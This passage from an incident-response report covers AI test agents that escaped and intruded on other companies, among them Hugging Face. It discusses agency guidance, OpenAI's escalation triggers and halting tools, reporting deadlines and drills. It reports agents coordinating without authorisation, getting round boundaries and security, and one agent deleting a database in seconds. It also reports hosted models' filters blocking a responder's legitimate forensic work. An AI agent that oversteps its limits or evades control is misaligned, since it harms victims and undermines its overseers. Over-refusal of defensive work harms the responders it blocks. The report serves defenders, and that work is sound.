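In the agencies' defence, they wrote the document for operators, who can do the most to prevent these incidents. Victims can use existing general guidance on intrusions from NIST and CISA. The five stages are meant to be used continuously rather than in a strict sequence, so an operator can warn victims before finishing its own investigation. Anthropic did so in July, three days after identifying its incidents.

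Still, ordinary guidance on intrusions does not cover the possibility that the intruder is a well-known company's runaway test, which is no longer remote. Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. A short companion document for victims would help, and the agencies could also act as a go-between for victims and operators. CISA has changed its incident reporting form to spot attacks that might be linked (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). If both a victim and an operator filed the form, a CISA analyst might notice a shared server name or storage account before the companies did.

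### OpenAI's reforms

OpenAI has announced changes to its own response that address the decision of 27 June more directly than the agencies' practices do.

OpenAI is developing escalation triggers, which are behaviours that staff must report upwards whatever they think the explanation is. They include unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and attempts to get round an agent's boundaries or another company's security. Each level of severity will have a set response. Such a rule could have led responders to report the 27 June alert to somebody more senior even though they already knew whose agents were involved. How well the triggers work will depend on their thresholds, which OpenAI has not published.

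OpenAI also plans to decide who may pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart, and which security, safety and other teams must take part. It has not said publicly which roles will hold these powers. Whoever approves a restart should first have to ask every team what it has seen, which might have revealed the message board before the restart of 7 July.

OpenAI is building a halting tool that will find runs anywhere in the company by workload, agent or type of evaluation. Responders who suspect an evaluation could then stop all its runs without first working out which one caused the alert. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends an evaluation automatically if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time. This is a sensible default for risky tests because it works even when nobody is awake. The system should save each run's memory and files before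 ending it, or investigators would lose their best evidence.

These measures deal with agents that OpenAI already suspects, so a halting tool would not have helped during the attack on Hugging Face.

### When hosted models refuse to help

A victim may also need an AI model for its own investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July attack with leading models hosted by other companies, which meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands and other traces. The providers' safety filters blocked these requests because the filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker.

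Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a freely available model it could run on its own machines, and used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider, which would have mattered even if the hosted models had worked.

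Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before an incident. It does not argue against safety filters, and it told the providers about its experience. Providers could instead approve known responders in advance, but a company would still have to send its secrets to an outsider, which in this case might even have been the agents' operator. Hugging Face has not named the providers it tried.

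A small company may not have the hardware to run a large model, but it could arrange access through a security firm that does, if it signs the contract before the incident. SANS asks companies to check whether they could switch to a model they control without a purchasing process.

### Reporting deadlines

Legal deadlines can expire before anyone knows who was responsible. The table lists the main rules, except those for individual industries. The EU and California entries show the law as of the start of 2026.

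| Rule | Deadline | What the report must contain about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| US securities rules, for listed companies | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material | Its nature, scope, timing and impact, but no culprit |
| US critical infrastructure law (CIRCIA), awaiting its final rules in late September | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes that a covered incident has happened | Information on the suspected culprit, if available |
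| EU NIS2 Directive, for essential and important services | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, and a final report a month after that | In the warning, any suspicion of an unlawful or malicious act, and in the final report the likely cause |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 72 hours after learning of a breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The nature of the breach, but no culprit |
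| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign | Five days after the developer learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach | The model and the chain of events |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | A short, plain description |
| California's data breach law | 30 days after discovery, to tell affected residents | A general description |

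CISA has proposed the limit in the CIRCIA row, along with a 24-hour limit for reporting a ransom payment, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Important details of the final rules were still uncertain when *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) described them. The European Commission has proposed extending the GDPR limit to 96 hours, so companies should check the current text.

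None of these rules requires a company to name a culprit it has not identified. The NIS2 warning comes closest, because the company has to indicate within a day whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. If one of its own agents might be responsible, it should write that it does not yet know and correct the report later. A company covered by NIS2 that detected an intrusion on Monday 13 July would have had to send its warning by the 14th and its notification by the 16th, but OpenAI and Hugging Face did not identify the operator until the 20th.

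A company may still have to report an incident after discovering that the agent was its own. The GDPR covers accidental breaches, and the US securities regulator said when it adopted its rule in 2023 that an accident can count as a cybersecurity incident. The rules written specifically for AI may cover less. SB 53 applies mainly to incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, and to some cases in which a model deceives its developer, so it probably wouldn't cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. Under the EU code, the five-day reporting period starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that is slow to recognise its own agents gets more time to report.

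### What to say in public

CISA, the FBI and their international partners have published *Communicating Under Pressure*, guidance for service providers on what to say after a major outage. They recommend starting with a factual summary and avoiding spin, according to ClearanceJobs. The same approach suits an incident whose cause is unknown. In the 2:40 example, the company could say that an automated process read credentials on one of its servers between two stated times, and that it has blocked the process and is replacing the credentials. It could add that it does not yet know who ran the process and is checking its own agents too.

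The last part is easy to leave out, and Hugging Face's notice left it out. Including it takes little effort and saves the company from having to withdraw an accusation. A company that suspects someone else's test has escaped can also add details that an operator could search for. Timestamping each update shows readers which statements later findings have replaced.

### A drill and the times to measure

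A company can rehearse the first hours of an incident in an afternoon, using a copy of its systems, fake passwords and a simple program that reads those passwords. The program does not need to be a capable agent. The agencies advise using AI systems to attack a company's controls only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems.

Only the controller knows what is really happening in a drill. Before each drill, the controller picks one of four cases at random: a company agent acting within its remit, a company agent acting outside it, a company agent hijacked by an outsider, or an outsider with no link to the company. If the answer were always a company agent, responders would learn to dismiss the alert. The controller is also the deconfliction contact for the drill, so nobody reports it to the police as the DNC did in 2018.

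The responder receives the first alert at an inconvenient hour and works through the six steps. The controller can then add complications:

- The team that runs the agent says from memory that the activity is not theirs, but its logs show that it is.
- The hosted model refuses to analyse the evidence.
- Email and the company's chat system stop working. A consultant quoted by Security Magazine begins exercises this way and finds that most organisations fall apart.
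- A supplier's test turns out to be the cause, and SANS suggests asking whether staff know whom to call and what they owe their customers.
- A second serious incident begins while the first is still open.

The controller records seven times.

| Time to measure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | First alert | The program can read no more passwords |
| Evidence | First alert | Protected storage holds a complete copy of the logs |
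| Ownership | First question to an internal team | A correct answer, backed by a record |
| Remit | The ownership answer | Somebody with authority confirms whether the task allowed the action |
| Pause | Decision to pause | The last suspect run stops |
| Outside contact | First clue that points to another organisation | Somebody there who can search its records replies |
| Public statement | First alert | An executive approves a text that contains only known facts |

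The controller should time ownership and remit separately, because a team can be quick to establish one and slow to establish the other, as OpenAI's responders were in June. The controller should also record every wrong answer and how confident the responder was in it, since a fast but mistaken accusation would otherwise count as a success.

The 2 hours 40 minutes that OpenAI had on 19 July is an upper limit for containment, not a good target. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds, too fast for any responder to stop it, so a company has to guard against actions like that by limiting the agent's access in advance.

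A few drills are enough to find missing phone numbers and permissions, but not to measure accuracy. A team that identifies the right case 80% of the time still has a 17% chance of getting eight drills in a row right.
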